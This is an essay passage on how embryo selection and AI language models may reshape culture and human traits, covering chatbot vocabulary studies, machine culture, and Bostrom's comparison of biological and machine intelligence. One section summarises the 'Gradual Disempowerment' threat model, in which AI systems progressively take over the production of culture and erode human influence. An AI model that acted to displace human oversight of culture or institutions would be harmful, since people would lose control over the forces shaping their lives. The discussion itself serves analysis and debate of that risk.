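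Scores of countries prohibit making genetically modified children, as Biopolitical Times points out, and so does a 1997 Council of Europe convention. The convention binds only the countries that have ratified it, which do not include the United States, China or Britain, though Britain has its own ban. Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in annual spending laws to stop regulators from considering applications. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui, who had edited a single gene in embryos, leading to the birth of three children. Embryo selection faces far fewer obstacles. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), writing about the US companies that sell it, call it "dangerously underregulated" in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*.

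### Genetic change that people choose

If embryo selection or editing ever becomes common, the resulting genetic change will have a cultural cause. Dairying also changed human genes, but unintentionally. With selection or editing, people would choose variants directly, and their choices would depend on laws, prices, advertising and opinions about what makes a good life.

Americans are fairly permissive about embryo screening. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for traits unrelated to health. When asked in the abstract, people approved more of screening for disease. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low intelligence almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Because IVF is expensive and physically demanding,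 actual use will probably stay well below 61% for a long time.

The use of embryo selection could still spread much faster than any gene variant. If the odds of using it grew by 20% a year, its share of births would rise from 1% to 50% in about 25 years. It could also disappear quickly after a scandal or a new law. And if parents in one decade want tall children and those in the next want calm ones, selection will have no consistent direction, and the changes may largely cancel out.

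Even rapid adoption would affect society only after a long delay. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 18 in 2045 and, at typical ages, become a parent in the mid-2050s. Suppose that from 2027 onwards 1% of children gained 5 points. In 2050, they would raise the average for all adults by only about 0.005 points, because most adults would have been born before 2027. The delay also makes mistakes hard to correct. The Society for Reproductive Medicine points out that nobody can know how well a score predicts diseases of old age until today's embryos reach that age.

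### Words learned from chatbots

Language models could change culture before a new generation grows up, and there is already some evidence that they have, first in writing. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences and found that words chatbots favour, such as "significant", had become more common in both. But authors may have pasted these words from a chatbot, and speakers often read from notes, so the increase doesn't show that anyone had learned them.

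Spontaneous speech is better evidence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed podcasts and used a classifier to keep only unscripted conversations, which left 824,634 episodes in a later version of the study. They looked for words that ChatGPT prefers, such as "delve". They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

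In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level within 18 months of ChatGPT's release. The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed none. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. Yakura and colleagues found no such increase when they repeated the test with earlier dates in place of the release date.

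The use of "delve" later fell to 15% below its expected level in science podcasts. By then, journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed common. As with pop songs, a cultural change that spreads within two years can mostly disappear within four.

An experiment tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break with other tasks, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the AI's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the AI's vocabulary.

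These studies provide convincing evidence about words but little about beliefs or norms. Changing one's religion or plans for a family has consequences that saying "mug" instead of "cup" does not. The experiment lasted a single session, and people also pick up words from human partners to a similar degree. Chatbots are unusual in their reach. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a few models, so a quirk in one of them can spread as a broadcaster's would, but through private conversations.

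### Machine culture

In *Machine culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argue more broadly that intelligent machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution. Machines produce new variants, such as strategies in the board game Go that no human player had tried. Chatbots pass on what they have learned from human writing, and recommendation systems influence selection by determining which songs, videos and opinions people see.

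It is less clear whether people keep what machines discover. In a 2022 experiment, Brinkmann and others placed an algorithm in chains of people solving a planning puzzle. The person immediately after the algorithm did better, but the advantage soon disappeared further down the chain as people returned to strategies that came more naturally. Dan Sperber's theory of attractors would predict this. *Experimental evidence for the propagation and preservation of machine discoveries in human populations* (2025), however, found that people did preserve a machine's strategy when they could learn it, it had a clear advantage, and they were unlikely to find it themselves.

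Like printing and television, language models let a few sources reach millions of people, and much of what they pass on is existing human culture because they learn from human writing. The size of their effect is still uncertain, but it could exceed that of television, which helped to lower birth rates in Brazil even though it showed everybody the same programmes. A chatbot can answer questions and adapt its advice to each user.

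AI models could also make culture more uniform. If most people learn from a few similar systems, selection has fewer differences to act on, which would worsen the loss of variety that worries Robin Hanson. Yakura and colleagues raise the same concern and add that future models will learn from people whose language earlier models have influenced, so human speech no longer provides an independent check. But models may also help small groups translate, teach and preserve their own traditions. The evidence so far is too narrow to show which effect is stronger.

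### Could culture stop depending on people?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that culture has served human needs partly because it could not exist without people. Humans had to invent, teach and live by every custom, so a culture that ruined its members' lives tended to lose them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and they increasingly communicate with one another. As they take over more of this work, ideas could spread because AI systems readily pass them on, or because they hold people's attention, even if they make people worse off.

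Speed makes the problem worse, because AI systems can copy and alter a text thousands of times in a day, while a song needs about a year to inspire other songs. Selection among those versions could produce large changes before anyone had experienced their effects. The argument doesn't require any AI system to be hostile or to disobey its user. Each company or government could adopt AI for sensible reasons, and people's combined influence over culture, the economy and the state could still decline.

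The historical part of this argument is open to challenge, because culture's dependence on people has never protected them very well. Slave-owning societies lasted for thousands of years because slaves had little say in which customs survived. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that this history supports their argument, since it suggests that people fare badly when the customs around them no longer depend on their consent.

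Another objection is that people will still have money and votes, so firms and politicians will need to please them. That is true as long as human work and support remain valuable, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make both less valuable. Their critics can also point out that capable AI could help people notice and correct harmful trends, which would be useful for norms whose effects take generations to appear. Whether it does so will depend on who controls the systems and what they use them for.

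For now, the argument is a forecast with little data behind it. People stopped using "delve" once they knew where it came from, which is mildly reassuring. But people can't reject an influence they haven't noticed, and almost nobody in the experiment noticed the AI's.

### Why biological enhancement is likely to be slower than AI

Nick Bostrom compared biological and technological routes to greater intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought genetic enhancement was feasible and could matter, partly because more capable people would speed up research, including research on AI. But he expected machine intelligence to overtake it. Children take decades to grow up, while a developer can copy a finished program immediately. Skull size also limits brain size. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips perform billions of operations a second.

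AI progress since then supports him. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects as well as a human professional. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A child conceived at the time of the first result would have been about four months old by the second.

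Making eggs and sperm from stem cells might allow more than one round of genetic selection per human generation. Scientists could take cells from the best-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points. That figure assumes an ideal genetic score, and nobody knows whether any score would remain accurate for combinations of variants that have never occurred in a living person. Researchers have bred mice from eggs and sperm made from stem cells, but doing so safely in humans is much harder.

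Bostrom's comparison concerns intelligence, and speed is not the only thing that matters about genetic technology. Preventing a severe inherited disease is worthwhile however capable computers become. AI progress could also slow because of government restrictions or technical obstacles, which would give biology more time to catch up. If AI progress continues, it may help scientists find the variants that cause disease and edit them more safely, though the resulting children would still take about 20 years to grow up.
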